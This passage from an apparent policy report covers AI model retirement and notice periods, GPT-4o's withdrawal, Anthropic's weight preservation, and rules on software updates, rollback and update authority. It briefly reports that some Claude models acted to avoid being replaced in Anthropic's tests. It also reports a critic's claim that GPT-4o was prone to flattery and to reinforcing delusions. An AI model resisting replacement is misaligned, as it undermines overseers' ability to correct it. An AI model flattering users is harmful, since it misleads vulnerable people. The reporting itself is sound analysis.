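2. *Closing to new customers.* Existing customers keep the model, but nobody else can start using it. On its cloud service, Google does this one month before the retirement date.
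3. *Shutdown.* The model stops answering requests sent to its name.
4. *Archiving or deletion.* The provider stores the weights or deletes them, and customers usually can't tell which.

The word "deprecated" can refer to several of these steps. In August 2025, Anthropic used it for a model that was closed to new customers, according to Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*. Anthropic and OpenAI now use it for a model that still works but is due to retire. Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing it, and began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash the same day.

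Closing a model to new customers can be an early sign that it will be deprecated. On 18 September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, to protect capacity, and said it was not deprecating them. Forty-five days later, it deprecated two of them, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash.

### How much notice customers get

OpenAI's policy has the longest notice periods of the three companies. The table draws on Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's and Google's pages, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

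| Provider and date of policy | Minimum notice | What happens to a fixed name at the end | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| Anthropic, December 2026 | 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |
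| Google's Gemini API, July to December 2026 | 2 weeks for previews; no general minimum for stable models | Requests fail or go to a newer model | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 2 November to 1 December 2026 |

OpenAI allows itself shorter notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. It gave developers three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Neither model looks like a specialised variant, and OpenAI stated no reason.

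Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each active model, usually about a year after release. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date was 15 October 2026, but the model was still active on 3 December. Because Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, Haiku 4.5 will run until at least February 2027.

The same model can have different retirement dates on different platforms. Amazon Bedrock, for instance, sets its own schedule for Claude. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer's forum post, reports finding no shutdown date for that model on one Google service and a date of 20 October 2026 on another.

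Google's rerouting keeps a customer's product running, but on a model the customer may never have tested. Google warned that Gemini 2.5 Pro's replacement works differently in several ways and no longer supports settings such as temperature. An untested answer may be better than none for a shop's chatbot, but an error message is safer for a program that decides who gets a loan, because someone will notice that the program has stopped.

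### How retirement affects safety

Providers and users find many of a model's weaknesses, such as prompts that get past its refusals, only after release. Filters can block some of these prompts, but the old weights remain vulnerable. Retiring the model keeps those weights out of use, as a version floor does.

Retiring a model also moves customers who would otherwise stay on it. If 30 percent of customers ignore every upgrade, a fix that exists only in the new model doesn't protect their users until the old model is shut down.

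A provider with fewer models has less to test. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 active models and two deprecated ones, so a change to a filter they all share might need 18 sets of tests. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* includes support, evaluation and safety monitoring among the costs of each extra model.

But a forced move can also break working products. Customers can't go back to the old model, and the provider can't roll back quickly unless it keeps the weights, the serving software and enough servers. Investigators lose evidence too. If a model gives dangerous advice in March and the provider retires it in June, nobody outside the company can repeat the request in July.

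### GPT-4o's withdrawal and return

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Chief executive Sam Altman promised plenty of notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026).

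OpenAI could restore GPT-4o quickly because it had removed the model from ChatGPT but not from its API, which developers use to access its models. It therefore still had the weights and working servers.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to an OpenAI help page, business, enterprise and education customers kept it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are assistants that users configure for particular tasks. Developers can use it until January 2027.

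OpenAI gave two main reasons for retiring GPT-4o: newer models let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If one ChatGPT user in 20 paid, 2 percent of those with access were choosing it daily.

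OpenAI didn't cite safety as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, but others did. VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that the model's training made it prone to flattery, emotional mirroring and reinforcing delusions. He saw the campaign to save the model as evidence of the problem, because it had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

The campaign is weak evidence for this, since people also fight to keep things that help them. It shows that some users wanted GPT-4o, but not whether it was good for them. Fortune reports that newer models had extra guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship some users had formed with GPT-4o, so some protesters may have objected to a safeguard. Others may have objected to real faults, since OpenAI acknowledged that it still needed to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or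 preachy responses".

To compare the models' safety, researchers could give both the same difficult conversations, such as one with a user who describes a delusion, and have clinicians rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them. They would also have to follow users for months, because dependence on a chatbot can develop slowly, and count any harm caused by retiring the model. The protests and OpenAI's usage figure can't replace these measurements. But the protests do suggest that 15 days' notice is too short for people who have talked to a model every day for a year, unless the model is dangerous enough to justify the hurry.

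### Anthropic's preserved weights

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term. It retires models to free capacity for new ones, but acknowledges that users lose models they value, researchers can no longer use them in comparative studies, and retirement creates risks to safety and "model welfare". The safety concern is that a model might act to avoid being replaced, as some Claude models have done in Anthropic's tests. The welfare concern is that a model might have interests that matter morally, which retirement could harm.

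Since then, Anthropic has retired eight models from its API, from Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. It has also been interviewing models before retiring them, according to Hong's personal blog post *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point" but has set no date.

Preserving the weights keeps that option open, because training the same model again would probably produce a somewhat different one. But a stored model is far from ready to serve:

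| State of the old model | What the provider keeps | What the provider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | The weights | Nothing until engineers rebuild the other parts |
| Rebuildable | Every part in the release record, tested on current chips | Bring the model back within days |
| Running on a few servers | The same, plus those servers | Serve researchers and a few customers |
| Ready to take over | The same, plus enough servers for the whole fleet | Roll back within minutes |

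Storing a model costs much less than serving it. Suppose a model has a trillion weights at 16-bit precision. The weights fill 2,000 gigabytes, so storing them at 2 cents per gigabyte per month costs $40 a month. If one running copy needs 32 chips at $2 an hour each, it costs about $47,000 a month even when nobody uses it. A company can therefore afford to keep every model it has released and still lack the capacity to run them.

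Stored models also become harder to revive as the provider replaces the chips they ran on and engineers stop maintaining the old serving software. Intact weights can then produce wrong answers, as they did during Anthropic's compiler fault in 2025. To catch such problems, a provider could store test questions with the model's original answers, then run the model once a year and compare its new answers with the originals. The provider also has to protect the stored weights from theft for as long as it keeps them.

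### Moving a customer to a new model

For a customer, a forced move is a release like any other, but with a deadline. Suppose a shop uses Claude Opus 4.5 to handle 500 returns a day. Anthropic announced the model's retirement on 23 November 2026 and recommends Claude Opus 5.5 instead. The shop might plan the move like this:

| Dates | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 to 29 November | Find every program that uses the old model, and test the new one on saved cases |
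| 30 November to 6 December | Run both models, but act only on the old one's answers |
| 7 to 10 December | Give the new model 10 percent of returns |
| 11 to 14 December | Give it half |
| 15 to 18 December | Give it all of them |
| 8 January | Last day for going back to the old model |
| 22 January | Anthropic shuts the old model down |

Finding every use of the old model takes care, because a forgotten script may still call it. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and access key. Retirement notices can also be confusing. In the forum post *Clarification needed*, an OpenAI customer asked whether a notice about a dated version of GPT-5 mini also covered the general name. OpenAI's current list includes both.

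Before a shop switches models, tests on its own cases can reveal regressions like the one a developer reported in a reply to Google's notice *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*. The developer complained that Gemini 3 Flash hallucinated 90 percent of the time on a simple task that an older preview model had handled reliably. This is only one person's account, and it doesn't show that the newer model was worse in general.

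The shop may have to change its code as well. Claude models since version 4.7 reject a custom temperature, so a shop that used a low temperature to keep answers consistent must remove the setting and rely on its prompt instead.

While both models run, staff compare the cases where the models disagree. By the end of 18 December, the new model has handled 3,200 real returns. If it makes a serious error once in 1,000 returns, the shop has a 96 percent chance of having seen at least one, provided staff recognise it.

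The old model then stays available as a fallback through the rush of returns after Christmas. If a fault appears by 8 January, the shop can return to the old model and still have two weeks to change its prompt or find another model. After that date, it should fix faults without going back, since going back would soon force a second switch.

This plan takes 60 days, and Google's customers may have far less time. On 1 December 2026, Google announced that from 15 December it would send requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which it had released only seven weeks earlier, to Gemini 4 Carbon. According to Releasebot's copy of the notice, the two models have the same interface and prices per token, but Carbon can use more tokens on complex tasks, which makes answers slower and more expensive. A customer with only two weeks to switch needs to have its test cases ready before the notice arrives.

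An old version of a customer's software can't work as before if the model it calls has retired. Since May 2026, Google has let customers save unchangeable revisions of an agent and split traffic between them, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. This helps them switch versions in stages, but the saved revisions still depend on the model they call. Customers who have trained their own variants of a hosted model can lose those too. OpenAI shuts the variants down along with the base model, and from 6 January 2027 it will stop letting any customer start new training through its self-service platform. It will shut down customers' variants of GPT-4o on 14 January.

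Some customers can't switch to a recommended replacement because it doesn't run where their data must be processed. The forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* came from the maker of a family wellness app that has to process its data in Canada. According to Google's notice, the app's model would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" on 20 October 2026, but the recommended replacements ran only in other locations. Google made Gemini 3.8 Flash available for processing in Canada on 9 November, about three weeks after that date. A provider could avoid such gaps by setting a retirement date only once a replacement works in every region where customers use the old model.

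### How long to keep an old model

A provider's strongest reason to keep the previous model ready to take over is that the new one might fail, and that reason weakens with time. Suppose keeping the previous model ready costs $300,000 a month, and a serious fault with no fallback would cost $10 million. If the chance of such a fault is 5 percent in the first month, the fallback is worth $500,000 that month and the provider should keep it. If the chance has fallen to 1 percent by the third month, the fallback is worth $100,000 and the provider can give up most of the servers running the previous model.

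A few servers should stay on longer, because some faults take months to appear and customers need time to move. Limiting access also reduces the risk from old weaknesses, since fewer people can exploit them. OpenAI lets some developers buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, though a small clinic may not be able to afford it. Google has sometimes postponed the shutdown instead. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image more than five extra months, until 15 March 2027.

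If a model has a dangerous weakness that filters can't contain, the provider should immediately close it to the users or tasks most at risk, even after promising six months' notice, and give everyone else as much time as the danger allows. A model's popularity doesn't make it safer to keep, but it is a reason to give its users more help with the move.

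## What regulators require when software changes

A company that has tested a new version may still need an authority's permission to release it. Some authorities approve each important change. Others approve a plan for future changes, ask only for notice, or step in after something goes wrong. Most legal systems mix these approaches.

Suppose a company sells a detection model, a neural network that marks things in images, as part of both software for finding bleeding on brain scans and a driver-assistance system for detecting pedestrians. It retrains the model on a year of new images, reducing missed targets from 6 in 100 to 4 in 100 without increasing false alarms. The engineering work is much the same for both products, but the legal duties differ greatly.

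### Approval before each change

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose disease is usually a medical device, and most such software needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The manufacturer must make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This includes improvements, so the retrained brain-scan model, which misses a third fewer bleeds, would probably need a new submission. For smaller changes, the manufacturer keeps its own record. FDA aims to decide on a 510(k), the most common kind of submission, within 90 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions.

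According to Insurance Journal (2025), China similarly requires regulatory approval for over-the-air car updates related to autonomous driving, so that carmakers can't use them to conceal defects or avoid liability. The company would therefore probably need approval for each retrained version of its pedestrian detector.

China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on 25 February 2025 tightening their supervision of cars with *combined driver assistance*, meaning systems like Tesla's Autopilot. The notice covers the approval, recall and updating of these cars, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. In August 2025 the market regulator published draft rules that would bar companies from releasing an update without filing it first, sending drivers software without thoroughly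 testing it, or using an update to hide a defect, according to Yicai Global's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*.

A mandatory Chinese safety standard for combined driver assistance systems takes effect on 1 January 2027. About 70 percent of new passenger cars in China have such a system, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*.

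### FDA's predetermined change control plans

In December 2022 Congress allowed makers of medical devices to have future changes authorised in advance. A manufacturer can describe the changes in a *predetermined change control plan* and submit it with the device. If FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It keeps the three-part plan that FDA's December 2024 text of the same title sets out in detail:

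1. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. It also covers how often updates will come, whether software or people will install them, and whether every device will get the same one.
2. The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, install the update and inform users.
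3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effects of the changes on each other, and the result of making all of them.

For the brain-scan software, the plan might allow yearly retraining on new scans of the same kind. Each year the company would test the new model on scans withheld from the engineers who trained it. If retraining caused the model to miss the pass mark, the company would have to record the failure and keep the old version.

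The changes must stay within the device's intended use, so the company couldn't use this plan to make the model look for tumours. FDA also recommends listing a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It will consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests limiting how far those updates can go.

One of the FDA's hypothetical cases shows how an improvement can fall outside a plan. A model in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, and the manufacturer can release a retrained model that does this if its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original's. In another scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise this ability, because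 the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

If a manufacturer doesn't follow its own plan, FDA would generally treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded" and could ask a court to have it seized or its sale stopped. FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

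*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found such plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7 percent), and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. FDA issued its final guidance only that December, so the share may have risen since. The figure also includes plans that manufacturers may never use.

At least one manufacturer has followed such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for finding the disease and for ruling it out. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, so that testing the model on patients it had already seen could not inflate its scores.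 They also had to show that the updated version did no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients. One case can't show how much time such plans usually save.

Most AI medical devices still change little after sale. *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising medical AI, reports that manufacturers generally lock them after authorisation. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 by June 2026.

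Other countries may adopt similar plans. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published the final version of *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, the document sets out principles for regulators that want to write their own rules and lists what a manufacturer's plan should contain. In the US, FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes final guidance on change plans for medical devices in general among the agency's priorities.

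Generative AI fits this system less easily. A detector gives a narrow range of answers, so the manufacturer can say in advance what a better version would do. A medical chatbot can answer almost any question, and retraining may change its answers in ways the manufacturer did not list beforehand. In August, FDA (2026) asked the public how it should assess generative AI devices before release and monitor them afterwards.

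### UN Regulation 156 and the new rules on automated driving

The UN's rules for vehicles require approval of the manufacturer's procedures and of certain updates. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) has been in force since 22 January 2021 and applies to cars, lorries, buses, trailers and farm vehicles whose software can change. It covers updates made in a workshop or over the air. The US and China have not joined the 1958 agreement under which the UN issued it, so it doesn't bind manufacturers there.

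Before approving a vehicle under the Regulation, an authority examines the manufacturer's *software update management system*, its procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. The authority's certificate for the system lasts up to three years. Zastrow writes that the manufacturer must record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, how and under what conditions it can run, and confirmation of adequate testing. The manufacturer must also record whether the update affects anything the authority approved.

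That last entry determines whether the manufacturer needs approval to update the pedestrian detector. If the detector controls automatic emergency braking and the retraining affects a braking requirement, the manufacturer must have the vehicle's approval extended before releasing the update. Otherwise, it can release the update without seeking an extension.

The Regulation also creates a *software identification number*, or RXSWIN, in which X stands for the number of the UN regulation that covers the system. Steering falls under Regulation 79, for example, so steering software has an R79SWIN. According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions belong to each number.

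This number is too coarse to replace a release record, because the manufacturer has to change it only when an update leads to a new or extended approval. Two cars could therefore run differently retrained detectors and show the same number. An inspector can still use it to check that a car's software is approved. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a document that interprets a newer set of amendments. Under that interpretation, a manufacturer updating registered vehicles would need a number for every type approval it assesses during the update, unless it plans no updates for the system concerned. The document also proposes that manufacturers no longer have to declare every change of software version.

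The rule on failed over-the-air updates, mentioned earlier, lets a vehicle enter a safe state instead of restoring the previous version. This can be much worse for the owner, because the car may then stay in the driveway until a technician arrives.

The UN has also prepared a regulation on automated driving, which the responsible UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and show that they manage safety properly throughout their organisation. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the car must record safety data for later inspection.

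The regulation has not yet entered into force. In a legal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force around the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) had expected it to enter into force about a month after its adoption.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

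The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for *high-risk* systems. These include systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. Before sale, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider does this itself for many uses, including hiring, but an independent body has to take part for most AI medical devices. The Act leaves cars largely to vehicle law, so the rules below apply to the brain-scan model and not the pedestrian detector.

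After a *substantial modification*, the provider must repeat the assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. For example, a provider that documented yearly retraining and its expected effects in the first assessment can release the retrained model without repeating the assessment.

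If it didn't, the answer is less clear. The retrained model is more accurate, and accuracy is one of the Act's requirements. A narrow reading would require no new assessment, because a compliant system that becomes more accurate still complies, while a broad reading would require one, because any change to accuracy "affects" compliance.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act also doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be, and that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in EU law on medical devices. The paper calls FDA's plans the most developed model outside the EU. A company that sells in both the US and the EU could therefore write one plan to FDA's standard and adapt it for the EU.

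A customer that makes a substantial modification to the model also takes on the provider's duties. A hospital might do this by retraining the model on its own scans.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month. Most systems on the market before the duties apply will come under the rules only after a significant change to their design. This protects existing users from a sudden loss of service, but it also gives providers a reason to delay major improvements.

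### Notice and correction after harm

US federal law doesn't require a carmaker to get approval before updating a driving system, so the company could send its new pedestrian detector to every American customer immediately. If the detector proved unsafe, the company would have to recall it under the procedure described earlier.

The EU also requires no approval for updates to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The provider must keep the model's technical documentation up to date and give it to the European Commission on request. If the retrained detector were part of such a model, the provider could release it the same day.

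Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test a model, and require the provider to comply with the Act or reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Next Web reported in August that fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't list rollback among these measures, but returning to a safer version could be one way to reduce the risk.

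Under the Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules will have to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell the distributors and, where relevant, the organisations that use the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities. A national authority can also order a correction, with a deadline of at most 15 working days.

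Suppose hospitals find that the retrained brain-scan model misses bleeds in children. The provider could disable it for children that day, go back to the old version if that one works for children, and retrain the model later. All three steps would fit the duty to correct.

A software fix can itself need approval. In September 2025, the carmaker Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7 cars in China because their assisted driving on highways might give too little warning in extreme situations. The remedy was an over-the-air update, and Insurance Journal reports that it was the second software fix for the SU7 to fall under China's recall rules. The rule on approving assisted-driving software would probably apply to this update too.

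Rules that take effect after harm work only if somebody notices the harm. *AEGIS* argues that FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in a model's performance, because it isn't a reportable event. For example, if hospitals buy new scanners and a bleed detector slowly goes from missing 4 bleeds in 100 to missing 7, each missed bleed looks like an ordinary error. A company would find the decline only by regularly comparing the model's answers with confirmed diagnoses. FDA therefore asks manufacturers with a change plan to explain how they will monitor performance after each update.

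### Does approval delay urgent repairs?

The delay caused by a regulator's review sometimes does more harm than the review prevents. Suppose a fault in brain-scan software harms one patient every ten days, a repair is ready, and the review takes 90 days. Waiting for the review would harm nine more patients. Suppose also that one repair in 20 has a fault of its own that would harm 40 patients before anyone found it. Even a perfect review would prevent harm to only two patients on average, so the company should release the repair at once.

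A restriction can reverse this result. If radiologists double-check the affected kind of scan during the review and prevent 90 percent of the harm, waiting harms about one patient and the review prevents harm to two. Requiring approval is therefore easiest to defend when the operator can contain the fault in the meantime, and hardest when the only alternative to the faulty version is no service.

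Under FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, the manufacturer of a device cleared through a 510(k) usually doesn't need a new submission for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity or only returns the device to the specification FDA cleared. This covers many ordinary bug fixes, but probably not a retrained model that performs differently from the cleared one.

The EU AI Act lets national authorities temporarily allow a high-risk system without a completed assessment for exceptional reasons, such as protecting people's lives. For AI in medical devices, only the exceptions in medical device law apply.

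A change control plan lets a manufacturer make repairs it foresaw, such as retraining for a new scanner, without waiting for another FDA review. It helps less with unforeseen problems, which are often the most urgent. A manufacturer can prepare for some of these by including a general repair in its plan, such as retraining on any group of patients for whom the model falls below a stated accuracy. FDA would have to decide whether that was specific enough.

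Releasing updates without approval is also risky. Jeep needed no federal permission for its faulty update of October 2025. A months-long review would be excessive for a routine update, but a regulator could ask for evidence of a few days' test driving without reviewing the software itself.

### Can small permitted changes add up to a large one?

FDA's main protection is a fixed reference like the one described earlier. Manufacturers compare each new version with the original device as well as with the last version. Suppose the original brain-scan model found 94 of every 100 bleeds, and the plan lets later versions fall up to 2 percentage points below that, perhaps in exchange for fewer false alarms.

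| Version | Bleeds found per 100 | Change from last version | Change from original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | – | – | – |
| First update | 93.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Passes |
| Second update | 92.5 | −0.7 | −1.5 | Passes |
| Third update | 91.8 | −0.7 | −2.2 | Fails |

An average can still hide a large change for some patients. If children make up 5 percent of the scans and the model finds 20 fewer bleeds per 100 in children, the overall detection rate falls by only one percentage point. FDA therefore asks which high-risk groups the manufacturer will test separately.

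Changes can also interact. A plan with five optional changes allows 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The impact assessment compares each single change with the original and considers all five together, so it directly covers seven combinations, including the original. It must also discuss how the changes affect one another, but nobody is likely to study the other 25 combinations one by one. The manufacturer has to test whichever combination it builds, so this gap matters most when hospitals receive different changes and several combinations are in use at once.

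When a manufacturer makes another submission for a device it has changed under a plan, FDA looks at the device's current performance but doesn't intend to review the earlier changes again. Once FDA clears the changed device, other devices can use it as their baseline for comparison. Performance could therefore still fall over several submissions, although FDA could stop the decline at each one.

UN Regulation 156 and the AI Act mostly deal with one change at a time, so small declines in performance could add up over many updates. This is less of a problem for vehicles approved by a fixed test. If a car must brake for a pedestrian at a certain speed, the twentieth version of the detector has to pass the same test as the first, and performance can fall only as far as the pass mark. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which leaves more room for decline. A European provider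 can close this gap by adopting FDA's comparison with the original version.

### Does a rollback need its own assessment?

None of these rules fully covers an operator that deliberately returns to an old version, so most of the last column below is an interpretation of general rules.

| Rules | Releasing the retrained detector | Going back to the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, without a change plan | Probably a new submission | Usually only a record, if this restores the specification FDA cleared |
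| FDA, with a change plan | No new submission if it passes the planned tests | No new submission if the plan covers rollback |
| UN Regulation 156 | The manufacturer checks the effect on the approval | The same check, except for automatic restoration after a failed update |
| China, driver assistance | Approval | Probably approval again |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A new assessment if the modification is substantial | Probably none, if the old version still complies |
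| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No approval | No approval |
| US federal vehicle law | No approval | No approval |

FDA comes closest to addressing rollback. It asks whether the manufacturer will have "criteria and/or a plan to roll-back an update", where applicable. A manufacturer that answers in detail can have its rollback plan reviewed along with the update.

An old version that was once approved may no longer be acceptable. For example, the company might go back to a model that met the AI Act's requirements when new, but that hospitals have since found to miss bleeds in children. It would then be knowingly installing a system that may no longer comply, and the duty to correct it would apply at once. Under Regulation 156, an old version may also lack a function that a later approval depends on.

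A partial rollback is more likely to need an assessment. If the company restores the old detector but keeps a newer security repair, it creates a combination that no authority has seen, and the usual checks still apply even if the company calls it a rollback.

China's approval rule could cause the most trouble in an emergency, because a carmaker might have to wait for permission to return to software that the authorities had already approved. The authorities could avoid this delay if, when approving each update, they also approved a return to a named earlier version. The carmaker would have to show that the earlier version still works with the car's other software and list that version's known faults. It should have this information anyway before it releases the update.

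## Who should hold update authority

Approval rules determine whether a company may release a version, but they mostly don't specify who controls the fleet afterwards. *Update authority* is the power to decide which version a fleet runs. It consists of four powers that different people can hold: stopping the fleet, restricting what it does, reverting it to an earlier version, and installing something new.

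Someone who misuses the power to stop a fleet can cut off a service and, if the machines are in traffic, cause accidents. The power to install software can be misused to make every machine do anything its hardware allows, including ignore later orders to stop. Reverting is less dangerous than installing because it can only restore existing versions, though some of those may have known security holes.

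### The case for and against each holder

Suppose a manufacturer writes the software for the delivery robots, a service company runs them day to day, hospitals own them, and a public regulator oversees their safety.

The service company has the best claim to stop the robots, because its staff watch them all day and know which ones are carrying urgent medicine. But it loses money while they stand still, so it may wait too long. The manufacturer gets reports from every customer and can spot a fault in one hospital before it appears in the next. But if it can stop the robots at will, it can also threaten to do so over an unpaid bill. Nurses will often notice a danger first, but they see only one building and may mistake an ordinary delay for a fault. The regulator has no sales to lose and can act when a company refuses to. But it usually learns of faults late, and it may be too cautious, since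 people blame regulators more for accidents than for missed deliveries.

Restrictions depend more on local knowledge. A hospital knows which ward has an outbreak of infection and should be able to keep robots out of it. But if 200 hospitals each write their own rules, the manufacturer has to test 200 configurations. The service company can apply a limit within minutes, but it has a reason to choose the limit that costs it least. The manufacturer knows which tasks its software does badly, but it could also switch off a feature to sell the next model, or impose its own views on what customers may do. A regulator can set the same limit for every company, so that a careful one doesn't lose customers to a careless one, but its limits may stay in force after the problem is gone.

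When a rollback is considered, the service company knows whether the old version still works with the current lifts and data. The manufacturer knows which security holes the old version has, but may resist a rollback that amounts to admitting a mistake. A hospital that lost a feature in an update can fairly complain, because it paid for a robot with that feature. However, a robot with an open security hole endangers patients and gives attackers a way into the hospital's network. The regulator can order a rollback that everyone else has a motive to avoid, but it rarely has the data to tell whether the old version was safer.

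Usually only the manufacturer can write new software, so the service company, the hospital and the regulator can mostly just accept or refuse it. If the manufacturer decides alone, it can fix a security hole in every hospital's robots overnight, but a stolen key or a bad decision can also affect every hospital. The service company can try an update on a few robots first, but it can also postpone the update forever. A hospital that can refuse updates can block those that remove features or collect more data, but its robots will go unrepaired if nobody there reads the notices. A regulator can check claims that the manufacturer has a motive to exaggerate, but checking them delays updates. The regulator should not be able to send software to the robots itself, because attackers would then target its systems and a government might be tempted to add surveillance.

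In the United States, a federal exemption lets certain third parties bypass software locks on medical equipment to diagnose, maintain or repair it. Manufacturers' trade associations challenged the exemption as a threat to their members' copyrights, but a court upheld it in September 2026 (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress*, 2026). The exemption helps a hospital when the equipment's manufacturer is slow or has gone out of business, but somebody still has to write and test the repair.

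### Austin's request and California's order

In late 2025 the Austin school district had evidence that Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses, but it had no power to stop the cars because Texas law keeps local bodies from regulating self-driving vehicles. After five more incidents in November, the district asked Waymo to halt operations around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo would not suspend service because it believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

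Waymo had a reasonable argument against a halt. It said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. If that holds near schools, and passengers who can't get a Waymo take a human-driven car instead, a halt could lead to more injuries than it prevents. But that figure is an average over all driving, and the district had video of the cars failing in one specific situation. The district also wanted only a narrow halt. If pick-up and drop-off take four hours a school day, it would have applied only on streets near schools, for 20 of the week's 168 hours. The passings continued into January, so the district was right to doubt that the update was enough.

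A limited power would have suited this case. It would have let the district order a restriction near its own schools for, say, ten school days, after which a state regulator would have had to extend or cancel it. If the district was wrong, some passengers would have gone without rides for two weeks.

California already had the power to restrict a deployed fleet. Companies need a permit from the state's DMV to run driverless cars there, so in November 2026, after Waymo cars entered construction zones, the DMV barred the company from freeways by changing its permit. The DMV didn't have to choose a software version or write a repair. The order applied only in California, but Waymo halted freeway driving across the United States, Claims Journal reported. California's regulator can thus affect passengers in Phoenix, who have no say in choosing California's government, although in this case Waymo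 could have kept driving on freeways in other states.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, went to court over how much control a supplier may keep. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

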